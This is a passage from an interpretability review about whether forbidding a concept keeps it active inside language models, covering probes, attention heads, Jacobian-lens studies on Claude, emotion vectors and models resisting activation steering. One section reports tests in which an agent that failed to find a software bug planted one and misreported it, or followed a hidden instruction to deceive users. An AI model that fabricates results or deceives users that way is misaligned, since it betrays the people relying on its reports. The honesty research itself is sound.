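Both kinds of ban raised the reading well above the level for prompts without the concept. In the first two rows, the reading for the direct ban differed little from the reading for direct mention. Averaged over all tokens, the ban's reading was slightly higher than direct mention's at layer 1 but did not quite reach it over the network as a whole. At the tokens tied to the concept, the ban's reading was 0.02 to 0.07 lower at every layer reported from layer 8 on.

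The last-token row, where the ban's reading is far above the one for direct mention, looks more like a white-bear effect, but the name's position in the sample prompts may be a simpler explanation. In the ban, the name comes just before the final full stop, while in the direct mention three more words follow it. Early in the network, the last token's activation may mostly reflect its nearest neighbours. In later layers the ban's reading fell, while the reading for direct mention stayed high. A ban worded "Leave white bear out of the description" would separate the effect of the prohibition from that of position.

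Much of the rise also appears before the network has processed anything. At layer 0, the stream contains only the learned codes of the tokens, so any difference between prompts can only come from their words. At the tokens tied to the concept, the layer 0 reading was already 0.80 under both the ban and direct mention, compared with 0.22 for prompts without the concept. That difference of 0.58 is more than two thirds of the largest difference at any layer, 0.81.

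The indirect bans, which were meant to rule out this explanation, do so only partly. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the indirect test in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, averaging over all tokens. In Mistral the largest rise, 0.53, was at layer 0, where a probe can respond only to words such as "arctic" and "mammal". In Gemma the rise was largest at the final layer, so later layers must contribute something. The indirect ban raised the average reading across layers from about 0.1 to about 0.5 in all three models, and direct mention raised it further, to between 0.55 and 0.77.

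Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that they didn't consistently find the strong form of the white-bear effect, in which banning a concept leaves a stronger trace of it than mentioning it does. They interpret their results as showing that the concept persists under suppression.

### Attention to the forbidden name

They had expected a ban to increase the model's attention to the concept's name. On average, attention was lower than under direct mention, but the published means don't add up. The text gives 0.001 for the ban and 0.012 for direct mention, along with a difference of only 0.002. The detailed results give 0.01189 for direct mention and a difference of −0.00194, so the mean for the ban must be

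$$0.01189 - 0.00194 = 0.00995$$

or about 0.010. The 0.001 is probably a misprint. Attention to the name therefore fell by about a sixth, while the printed means would imply a fall of more than nine tenths.

Some heads did attend to the name more under the ban. Head 4 of layer 14 gave it an extra 0.068 of its attention, and the other nine heads with the largest increases, all in layers 8 to 15, gave it between 0.019 and 0.059 more. The wording of the prompts could explain part of this too. The name is closer to the end of the ban, so heads that favour recent tokens would give it more weight. The ban also has fewer other words, so softmax would leave more attention for the name.

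Ramnauth and Scassellati also compared the ban with the unrelated one, to check whether any prohibition would have the same effect. They had only seven matched pairs, probably because a prompt that bans flowers rarely contains the words "white bear". Average attention to the name didn't differ reliably between the two bans. They list five heads that attended more to the name under the relevant ban, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.016. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so about 16 would reach 0.016 by chance. Three of the five heads also ranked among the top ten in the comparison with direct mention, but both comparisons use the same ban prompts, so they aren't independent evidence.

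### Failed bans and the wording of the answers

Ramnauth and Scassellati removed every answer that used the forbidden words before analysing the bans, so the leak rate had to be zero. They kept 375 of 408 answers for the direct ban and 380 of 408 for the indirect one. If all the missing answers used the forbidden words, the direct ban failed 8% of the time. The words appeared in 10% of answers when the prompt didn't mention the concept, so the direct ban may have reduced their use much less than the drop from 10% to zero suggests.

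Removing the failed answers also limits what the probe results can show. A higher probe reading for the concept in failed answers than in successful ones would suggest that the trace affects what the model writes, but this comparison is impossible with only the successful answers.

The researchers also scored how similar each remaining answer was in meaning to the forbidden concept. Answers scored 0.285 under the direct ban and 0.273 on matched prompts without the concept, which the researchers interpret as the concept leaking into the answers. But answers under the unrelated ban scored 0.297 on its matched prompts, so they were slightly closer to white bears than answers under the ban on white bears. The exclusion affects this comparison because it removed the answers closest to the concept from only one side. Even so, a higher score than on prompts with no ban is weak evidence that this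 particular ban caused the increase.

### The probability of the forbidden word

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to produce a word it had been told not to mention. They built 5,000 prompts that introduce a topic, ban a word, and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. For example, a prompt about farm animals bans the word "sheep" and goes on to discuss cows and pigs. The added text was related to the topic, grammatical but with little content, or a repetition of what came before. They tested nine models, from GPT-2 small to GPT-OSS-20B.

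They defined rebound as

$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{word}\mid \ell) - \text{average of } \log_2 p(\text{word}\mid \ell \ge 0.95)$$

where $\ell$ ranks the length of the extra text from 0 to 1 for each model. A rebound of 3 bits means that the word is eight times as likely as after the longest texts. With related text, the peak rebound was about 13 bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 28 bits in Bloom-560M. The first corresponds to a factor of several thousand and the second to a factor of hundreds of millions. Related text usually produced the largest rebound and repetition the smallest, although the order varied between models. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or even the reverse.

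These figures are large, but their baseline is the same ban followed by more text, so they don't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of a recent mention. A word is often more likely when it has just appeared than when it appeared a thousand tokens ago, whether or not the prompt banned it. The prompt "Please mention sheep" might produce the same decline. In eight of the nine models, the rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the extra texts, which is consistent with the effect of a recent mention wearing off.

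Mann and colleagues also designed a neutral prompt without the ban, but they measured the rebound sizes they report against the long-text baseline. If removing the ban also removed the only mention of the word, even a comparison with the neutral prompt could not separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word.

Mann and colleagues disabled attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time to find out which ones affected the forbidden word. About 27% of heads raised the word's probability and 30% lowered it, but most of these effects were tiny. The largest reached about 4 logits, and 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Early layers tended to lower the word's probability. The strongest individual suppressors were in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17.

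This is causal evidence that certain middle-layer heads make the forbidden word more likely, but it doesn't show that the ban activates them. A head that copies recent words would also promote "sheep" after an ordinary mention such as "I like sheep", and a copy-suppression head such as GPT-2 small's head 10.7 would make the word less likely whether it was banned or just mentioned. Repeating the ablations with an ordinary mention in place of the ban would show whether the heads behave differently when a word is forbidden.

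### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compared an instruction not to mention a concept with an ordinary mention of it. They studied Anthropic's Claude models with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of the final residual stream for a small change in each number of the stream at an earlier layer. For every layer $\ell$, the researchers average this table over token positions and 1,000 text samples:

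$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result to token scores with the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose that a stream has only two numbers. A middle layer stores "bear" in the first, and later layers usually copy it to the second, where the unembedding vector (0, 1) picks it up. An activation of (2, 0) would give "bear" a score of 0 if one applied the unembedding vector directly. With

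$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

the activation becomes (0, 2) and "bear" scores 2, leaving normalisation aside.

Averaging over many texts picks out activations that make a word more likely generally, rather than only in one context. The lens approximates the effect of later layers as linear, and its readings are noisy in the first third of the network. It also has only one vector per token, so it can't represent a concept that needs several tokens.

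### Naming a concept, thinking about it and not thinking about it

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy an unrelated sentence, such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and added an instruction about something else. They applied the lens only to the copied words, so the reading could not come directly from the words of the ban, as it can when averaging over the whole prompt.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to keep a category in mind while copying a sentence, and in another it had to work out a sum. When the model copied the sentence after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits, for example, "orange" topped the lens's list at several layers. The researchers counted a trial as positive if the target topped the list at any layer for any copied token.

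With no instruction about the target, the target almost never topped the list. When the prompt mentioned the target without asking the model to do anything with it, the target came first in most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the target raised that rate only modestly, and telling it not to think about the target left the rate roughly the same as a mention did. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant to the task reduced the rate well below that level in every model tested.

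This comparison is the most useful for separating the effect of a prohibition from the effect of naming something. Naming the target accounts for most of the rise, and forbidding the model to think about it changes little. Gurnee and colleagues also call their result a white-bear effect, but they mean that the concept appears more often than it does with no instruction. Wegner found a difference between two groups who both had the white bear in mind.

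The measure is coarse, however, because a trial in which the concept tops the list at one copied token counts the same as a trial in which it does so at ten. A ban could therefore weaken or strengthen the concept without changing the rate.

In an earlier experiment, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told nine Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured the strength of the word's representation directly, as how closely the activations pointed in the word's direction, averaged over the copied tokens. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to think about it, most models still represented it more strongly than unrelated words.

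The unrelated words show how much activity to expect by chance, but they weren't in the prompt, so some or all of the remaining activity after "don't think" could come from naming the word. The difference between the two instructions is stronger evidence because both name the word. To check whether positive and negative wording alone could explain that difference, Lindsey tried statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". In Claude Opus 4.1, these produced a much smaller difference or none. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

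Lindsey also found that the trace faded to baseline by the final layer in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, but stayed above baseline in the Claude 3 models. In newer models, the word could therefore be active in the middle layers with little direct effect on the next token. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 25 open-weight models tested could reduce a concept's activation to about its level without the instruction when told not to think about it, though a weak trace remained in some.

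### Words about failure

An instruction not to think about something can raise activity related to other ideas. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the copying task with 40 concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in its base model, the version before it was trained as an assistant. The concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial, whether the model was told to think about it or not to. With "don't think", "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials in the assistant model and 30% in the base model, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials in the assistant model and 17% in the base model. With "think", neither appeared in any trial of either model.

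Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the assistant model is registering its failure to suppress the thought. The instruction alone could also bring up words about failure, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations because suppression almost never succeeded. Their interpretation would be more convincing if "damn" appeared less often in successful trials under the same instruction. For now, the result shows that the prohibition changes the model's activity beyond keeping the concept present, and that assistant training makes this change much larger.

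### What each baseline can show

The rise from a prompt without a concept to a prompt that bans it has two parts. If $r$ is the reading in each condition,

$$r_{\text{ban}} - r_{\text{absent}} = (r_{\text{mention}} - r_{\text{absent}}) + (r_{\text{ban}} - r_{\text{mention}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of naming the concept, and the second is the effect of forbidding it. For example, at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Ramnauth and Scassellati's probe, using the tokens tied to the concept, read 0.260 without the concept, 0.895 under direct mention and 0.829 under the ban. Naming the concept therefore raised the reading by 0.635 and forbidding it lowered the reading by 0.066, for a total rise of 0.569.

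Their direct mention was a request to include the concept, though, and that request may itself have increased the reading. If an ordinary mention would have given a reading of 0.80, the ban would have added 0.029. So a reading below direct mention doesn't prove that the ban weakened the concept. Testing that requires comparing the ban with a mention that carries no request, as in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment.

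| Baseline | What a higher reading under the ban would show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | Naming the concept, banning it or adding any instruction had an effect | Probe readings much higher |
| No instruction | The same, on an otherwise identical task | Higher in the Claude models tested with the lens; little or no difference in most open-weight models |
| Ordinary mention | The ban added to the effect of naming | About equal in Claude |
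| Request to include the concept | The ban left a stronger trace than a request to use the word | Mostly equal or lower on probes; average attention lower, some heads higher |
| "Think about" | The ban left a stronger trace than deliberate thought, as in Wegner's experiment | Lower in all nine of Lindsey's models |
| Unrelated ban | The effect was specific to the banned concept, provided both prompts name it | No reliable difference in average attention; answers slightly less similar to the concept |

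An unrelated ban is a fair control only if both prompts include the same concepts. One could put white bears and flowers in the scene and then ban mention of one or the other, so that only the target of the ban changes. Swapping the order in which the scene introduces them would also help to remove the effect of position.

On the current evidence, the concept persists mostly because the prompt named or described it. The prohibition seems to add little, and the model represents the concept more weakly than when it is told to think about it. The attention heads that Ramnauth and Scassellati found are the best candidates for an increase caused by the prohibition, but nobody has compared how those heads respond to a prohibition and to an ordinary mention with the name in the same place. The results also come from short tasks, so they don't rule out a delayed rebound after a model stops suppressing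 a concept, which is closer to what Wegner measured.

### Whether avoiding a concept requires representing it

A model might keep a concept active because it has to represent the concept to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or a different country. They used 63 items on which the model reliably did both.

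They then removed the direction that the Jacobian lens associates with the implied concept, "France". Removing it from layers 75 to 92% of the way through the network made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from layers 38 to 54% through hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to choose another country.

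In a control experiment, inhibiting the direction of another concept of the same kind by an equal amount also increased mistakes, but significantly less. The earlier representation of "France" therefore seems to help the model avoid saying the word, while the later one helps produce it. This is stronger evidence than a probe reading because it shows what happens when the representation is missing.

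If bans on a word work the same way in ordinary writing, some of the persistent activity helps the model obey the instruction, and erasing that activity could make the forbidden word more likely. The experiment tested only single-word answers to a question, so it doesn't show how a model avoids a subject over several paragraphs. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the same representation to recognise a concept and to produce it.

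## Whether reading and producing a concept share a representation

To obey a ban on the word "bear", a model first has to read "bear". Perception-generation coupling is the hypothesis that a model uses the same internal representation to read a concept and to produce it. If so, a ban could make the model more likely to say "bear", because reading the ban would activate the representation that produces the word.

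The hypothesis contains two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that reading a prohibition activates the representation that would produce the forbidden word. Supporting it requires showing both that the prohibition activates a representation and that this representation makes the word more likely. The strong claim is that blocking production makes the representation stronger than it is when the model reads the same words and is free to use them. The weak claim could be true even if the strong one is false, since reading "bear" might have the same effect whether or not the model may then say it. No known study establishes the strong claim for emotions or any other kind of concept.

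### Representations used for both speech and silent reasoning

The best evidence for a shared representation comes from the Claude experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The direction the Jacobian lens assigns to a word is tied by construction to saying that word, so the test is whether Claude also uses that direction when it isn't going to say the word.

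Models often use the same representation to read a concept and to produce it. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without writing "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps changed the answer to match the new concept in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the "spider" direction wasn't just encoding the number.

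A representation added while the model reads can also affect what it says later. The researchers added the "lightning" direction to the user's message and asked Claude whether it detected an implanted thought. Claude named lightning when it answered the question, but not earlier in its reply. They then disabled the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copied lens directions from one position to another, and the rate at which Claude reported implanted concepts fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads in those layers didn't reduce the rate.

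The shared part of a concept's representation seems to be small. Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude's activations just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about lightning" and split each concept's vector into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet when Claude had to think of a sport, for example, and name it, swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a swap of the remainder scaled to the same size.

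They also tested whether changing what a model would say changes what it does silently. They took transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, cut each off at a random turn and added a question asking the model to reflect. They then trained the model only on a written reflection about honesty and other principles. During testing, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect.

One test used transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. The model then wrote a progress report, which a grader scored from 0 (openly admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The other test gave the model a role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user.

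| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Original, ethics directions removed | Trained model | Trained, ethics directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Training on thousands of ethical reflections could improve honesty in many ways, so the removal experiment is more informative than the improvement itself. The researchers removed lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training. In the planted-bug test, this cancelled most of the gain and left the original model unchanged, which is good evidence that the new behaviour depended on those directions. The second test is weaker evidence because the removal also made the original model more deceptive, raising its score by 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the trained model.

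### Using a property without naming it

The same study contains evidence against complete sharing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Spanish passages and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, Claude named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. Writing Spanish therefore didn't depend on the representation Claude used to name Spanish.

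A second experiment separated reading a concept from producing it in the activations. Claude read JavaScript code after being told to imagine that it was Python. The instruction made "Python" much more active in the lens but barely moved a probe for Python code from which the researchers had removed the lens directions. Real Python code moved that probe strongly. Across four such properties, real examples shifted the probes by three to six standard deviations, while instructions to imagine the property shifted them by about one at most. Conversely, a past-tense sentence strongly activated the tense probe, but "past" ranked low in the lens.

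Whether reading and producing a concept share a representation depends on what the model produces. For example, a ban on the word "Spanish" might activate the representation for saying "Spanish" without affecting the mechanism for writing in Spanish.

### Where instructions take effect

Reading and producing a concept could also fail to share a representation because an instruction affects the model's writing more than its reading. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested this with yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or plausible. They trained probes to predict the correct judgement from activations at either the text being judged or the answer. They placed the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples.

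The accuracy of the probes at the text stayed within 0.7 percentage points of its average across these prompts, compared with 2.2 points at the answer. When the instruction comes second, it can't affect the text's activations, because tokens can't attend to later ones. The small variation therefore suggests that putting the instruction first adds little information about the judgement to those activations. The models' own accuracy correlated with that of the probes at the answer (rank correlation 0.62), but not with that of the probes at the text (−0.15).

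Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention to the instruction. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points when they blocked it only from the text, and by 58 points when they blocked it from everything after the instruction, although probe scores at the answer fell by only 3 points. The 58-point drop probably overstates how much the ability to judge depends on the instruction. Accuracy fell from about 66% to about 8%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Most of the answers were probably neither "yes" nor "no", since the models could no longer access the request for those words.

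Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, mainly increased the information at the answer and left the text's activations much the same. The difference between the two stages also depended on the task. For world knowledge, the correlation with the model's answers to individual items was 0.70 for probes at the answer and 0.29 for probes at the text. The correlations were closer for grammar (0.56 and 0.37), and both were low for reasoning about other people's beliefs (0.22 and 0.15).

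These results show that instructions have most of their effect where the model answers, but they don't show that the two stages use different representations. Waldis and colleagues trained separate probes for each stage, and both probes could be detecting the same direction. A better test would be to train a probe on the text and apply it to the answer. Also, none of the tasks included an instruction to avoid a concept.

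The finding about instruction tuning seems to conflict with the Claude experiments, but both can be true. In the Claude experiments, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feeling no more pain. While the trained assistant was still reading the message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous", but at the same position in the base model it showed "pain" and "feels". Training had therefore changed what the model represented while reading, but a probe for the correct judgement wouldn't detect new activity related to the assistant's reaction.

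### Emotions in the activations and in the reply

Emotions are a useful test case because a model can recognise an emotion in a message without expressing it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

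The resulting vectors responded when the model read emotional text, even if the emotion was only implied, as in a message about an eviction notice. They also affected what the model produced. The "sad" vector directly raised the logits of words such as "grief" and "tears". When the researchers added the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity, Claude chose that activity more often, and the "hostile" vector had the opposite effect. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well its natural activity predicted Claude's preferences.

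This supports the idea that reading and producing a concept share a representation, but one of the reading tests partly measured production. For the messages that implied an emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues measured activations just before Claude's reply. All 12 example messages activated the "loving" vector at that point, including the one about a break-in, which fits the researchers' suggestion that Claude was preparing a sympathetic answer.

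The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it, so they didn't test suppressed expression. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that such a ban leaves plenty of other clues. It used static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context and so can't represent what a sentence means as a whole. Averaging these vectors over a story identified the right emotion out of 12 in 41 to 51% of cases, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. In a set of comments, removing every comment that named an emotion or used a synonym reduced the AUC by only about one point, to between 0.78 and 0.81. A probe may therefore detect a forbidden concept through the words that usually accompany it. Such word associations don't explain why adding an emotion vector changes Claude's choices.

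Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, compared the emotion a probe could detect with the emotion in a model's replies. On short Reddit-style messages, a probe on Qwen3-4B's final layer identified the user's emotion from seven options 79% of the time. But only 18% of the model's replies to angry messages expressed anger. A system prompt saying that the model always remained calm reduced this to 6%. In a Llama model of similar size, the same prompt reduced it only from 16% to 14%.

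This shows that a model can represent a user's anger without replying angrily, but it doesn't show that the model was suppressing anger of its own. Zhang and Zhong used the calm prompt only to classify replies and didn't measure its effect on the activations, so they can't say whether the internal signal rose, fell or stayed the same.

In a separate experiment without the calm prompt, a probe could still detect the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy faded quickly. Part of that signal could come from the reply itself, because one can infer from an apology or a calming explanation what sort of message prompted it.

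To test the strong claim, a researcher could give a model the same upsetting message in two conditions, asking it to express its reaction in one and hide it in the other. Both prompts should name the emotion equally often. The researcher would then supply the same neutral reply in both conditions and measure the emotion vector's activation over those words. Higher activation when the model is asked to hide its reaction would support the strong claim, though activation might also rise because the model is monitoring for the emotion.

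### Priming and monitoring

Priming and monitoring could also explain why a concept is active when the prompt forbids it. In priming, a word or description in the prompt activates related representations, whether or not the prompt forbids anything. In monitoring, the model keeps the concept active so that it can recognise and avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest monitoring as one interpretation of their results.

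| Situation | Priming predicts | Monitoring predicts | The strong claim predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban describes the concept without naming it | The same rise as the description alone; no rise if only the exact word can prime | A larger rise than the description alone | A larger rise than the description alone |
| The same word appears without a ban | The same rise as with the ban | A smaller rise, or one that fades sooner | A smaller rise |
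| Only the sampler blocks the word | No rise | No rise, since the model has no information about the ban | A rise, if blocking the output is enough |

The weak claim is compatible with priming, but adds that the activated representation helps to produce the word. It predicts a rise for an ordinary mention, and for an indirect ban if the model works out which concept is being described. It does not predict a rise for a sampler ban, because the model reads no prohibition.

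A ban applied at the sampler is the purest case of blocked production. The strong claim fails there in a standard transformer because the ban takes effect only after the network has finished computing. The strong claim can therefore hold only for how a model responds to reading a prohibition.

The existing results for indirect bans don't show which explanation is correct. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared these bans with prompts that left out both the concept and its description, and all three explanations predict a rise from that baseline. Models told not to mention self-harm also often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead, and those words could raise a probe's reading under any of the explanations. The results lack a comparison with prompts that describe the concept without forbidding anything, such as one that mentions a large white arctic mammal.

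For an ordinary mention, the evidence favours priming, because mentioning a concept put it at the top of the lens's list in Claude about as often as forbidding it did. This doesn't rule out monitoring, since a representation can be equally active in two tasks but matter in only one. In the Spanish experiment, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whether Claude had to name the language or continue the text, but only naming the language depended on the "Spanish" direction. Priming could put a concept into the activations, and the model could then use it to avoid the word.

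Removing the representation can test whether the model uses it to avoid the word (monitoring) or whether it is a strengthened urge to say the word (the strong claim). Removal should cause more mistakes if the model is monitoring and fewer if the strong claim is right. When Claude had to avoid naming an implied country, removing that country's direction from earlier layers caused more mistakes, and removing it from later layers caused fewer.

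The first result supports monitoring. The second shows that the late representation still pushed towards the forbidden answer, as the weak claim requires, but the sentence alone could have activated that representation. This result doesn't support the strong claim, which requires the late representation to be stronger than when Claude reads the same sentence and is free to name the country.

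## Compensation across later tokens and across training

Studies of self-repair measure how a network responds to an intervention within one forward pass. Over a longer answer, a model can also recover by using the text it has already generated. Training can compensate more slowly, by changing which components are able to respond.

### Restarting an off-topic answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic and counted how often the models returned to the question. They asked 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered the model towards an unrelated subject at one layer for every token it generated. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, called latents. The researchers adjusted the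 steering strength for each latent so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model scored the attempts and counted a new one only where the text explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right".

In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by describing standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second attempt still mentioned a law of optics, so the steering was still affecting the text.

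Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of all answers, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Four smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families did this less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Recovery is rare even in the model that shows it most, although the measure misses answers that return to the question without an explicit restart. Steering with directions taken from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate, 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

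Restarts were most common when the steering was slightly weaker than the adjusted strength. Much weaker steering left little to correct, and much stronger steering made the text break down into repetition.

To find features involved in restarting, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's activity on correct answers with its activity on answers shuffled between questions. They identified 26 latents this way and set them to zero while steering continued. As a control, they did the same with random latents that were active about as often and as strongly.

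| Latents removed during steering | Answers with a restart | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random, matched for activity | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Removing the selected latents cut restarts by 25% and hardly changed the quality of first attempts, while removing random ones had no reliable effect. This is good evidence that the selected latents contribute to restarting, but about three quarters of restarts still happened without them.

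The function of these latents is less clear. Eighteen were more active on off-topic text and eight were more active on relevant text, yet removing either group reduced successful restarts on 20 new prompts, by 30 to 45% according to McKenzie and colleagues. Removing all 26 latents had a smaller effect, lowering the rate by 24%, from 5.0% to 3.8%. With about 240 answers in each condition, those rates correspond to 12 and 9 answers, so the differences between the groups could easily be noise.

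The restart seems to depend mostly on what the model has already written. The researchers switched the steering off and gave the model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers as the start of its own answer. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of these cases, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted only 2 to 3% of the time on the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped. Continued steering therefore makes recovery harder. But off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, so a restart doesn't show that the network detected the added vector.

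Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues used 447 episodes to test whether any recent on-topic text would have the same effect. They scored steered text in three conditions, on a different scale from the one above:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preceding passage | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
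| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The supplied passage, which matched the model's own text in length, accounted for about half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, from internal mechanisms that the correction activates, or from both. Selection may also contribute, because they counted an episode only if the last attempt scored higher than the first. The model's own text had therefore been selected for its higher score, while the continuations after the supplied passage had not. A fairer comparison would keep each correction phrase, generate several new continuations under steering and score all of them.

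Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made restarts more common, but the proportion that improved the answer stayed the same. The model wasn't steered during that training, so it may have learned to write corrections without learning to resist steering.

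This kind of recovery differs from the Hydra effect, in which later layers respond within the same forward pass and nothing appears in the text. In the steering experiment, the off-topic answer becomes part of the input, and a model could correct a bad draft in the same way regardless of what caused it.

### From latent steps to written reasoning

A model may also switch between two ways of working out an answer. *LatentChem* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry model that can reason in words or in latent thinking steps. In a latent step, a small adapter feeds the vector from the top of the network back in at the bottom, and the model doesn't choose a token. As in LIFT, later steps then receive far more information than a single token could carry.

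The model was first trained on worked solutions written out in words. The last stage of training used reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers for having the right format, being chemically valid and being correct, but not for being brief. The model then stopped writing out its reasoning. After its latent steps, it usually produced a single full stop or colon before the answer.

The latent steps helped the model perform better. Performance generally fell when Ye and colleagues replaced the earliest steps with random noise. On a chemical reasoning benchmark, the model also won about 60% of non-tied comparisons against a version that reasoned in words.

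Ye and colleagues then limited how many latent steps the finished model could take. It wrote almost no reasoning when allowed six or more steps, but written reasoning returned when the limit was lower, even though the prompt contained no instruction to produce it. They interpret this as a flexible trade-off between latent and written reasoning that depends on the model's available capacity.

A simpler explanation is that the model reverted to earlier behaviour. It had learned to write out its reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and may have learned to skip this step only when it had completed a full run of latent steps. Cutting the run short would then put it in a less familiar situation, where it reverted to writing out its reasoning. To test whether the written reasoning compensates for the missing latent steps, researchers could block it and measure the loss in accuracy. If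 it does compensate, accuracy should fall much more when the model has few latent steps than when it has many.

In this experiment, blocking latent reasoning brought back written reasoning. A claim about suppressed output would need evidence of the reverse, that blocking written reasoning raises latent activity, which the experiment doesn't provide. Testing that would mean banning the written steps, keeping the number of latent steps fixed and measuring how the latent vectors change. Reinforcement learning did move reasoning from words into latent steps, but by changing the model's weights while the model was still allowed to write.

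### Why an undamaged model would compensate

Language models don't normally lose whole attention heads during training, so it isn't obvious why they would learn to make up for losing one. Dropout is the most direct explanation, because it randomly disables parts of a model during training, which rewards the model for not relying on any one part. But Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, as did Gupta's group, and those models were trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. Dropout could still strengthen the effect in models that use it, and one could measure this by training two models that differ only in whether they use dropout.

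Iterative refinement, in which several layers can improve the same draft answer, does not require damage during training. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) provides some support for this in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. When the researchers skipped a middle or later layer, the layers after it showed clear self-repair. A model that ran a single block repeatedly also performed about as well as one with six different layers.

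The second result shows that repeating one kind of step can be enough for these tasks. It doesn't show that the six layers of the ordinary model all do similar work, because the looped model is a separate network. The results for early layers also limit the hypothesis. When an early layer was skipped, later layers didn't make up for it, so some early work apparently has no later substitute. Rushing and Nanda similarly allow that some tasks in language models may be too basic or too demanding for several heads to duplicate. They cite the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small as part of a complex circuit that would be hard to repeat across layers.

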